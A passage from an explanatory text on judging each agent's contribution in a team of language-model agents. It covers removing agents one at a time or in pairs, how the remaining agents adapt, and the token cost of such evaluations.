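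The effect of removing an agent also depends on whether the remaining agents can respond. If the improved agent disappeared and its partner carried on as before, the chance of success would fall from 93% to 30%. If the partner had time to notice, it would start working again and succeed 80% of the time. The 63-point drop measures what the improved agent contributes now, and the 80% measures how well the system could manage without it.

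Removing one agent at a time can overlook the value of agents that duplicate one another. If two agents each catch every error, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets every error through. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that when agents' contributions interact in this way, giving each agent a single number cannot account for the results of every possible group. A designer should therefore also try removing some pairs before deciding that an agent is useless.

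All this takes many runs, because language models' results vary and agents need time to adapt, and that can be expensive. In *Worse Together*, running 74 of the scenarios once with a team of Opus 5 agents used about 3.4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Designers can also hold language models' behaviour only roughly constant, since a new model will write different messages even when it does the same job.
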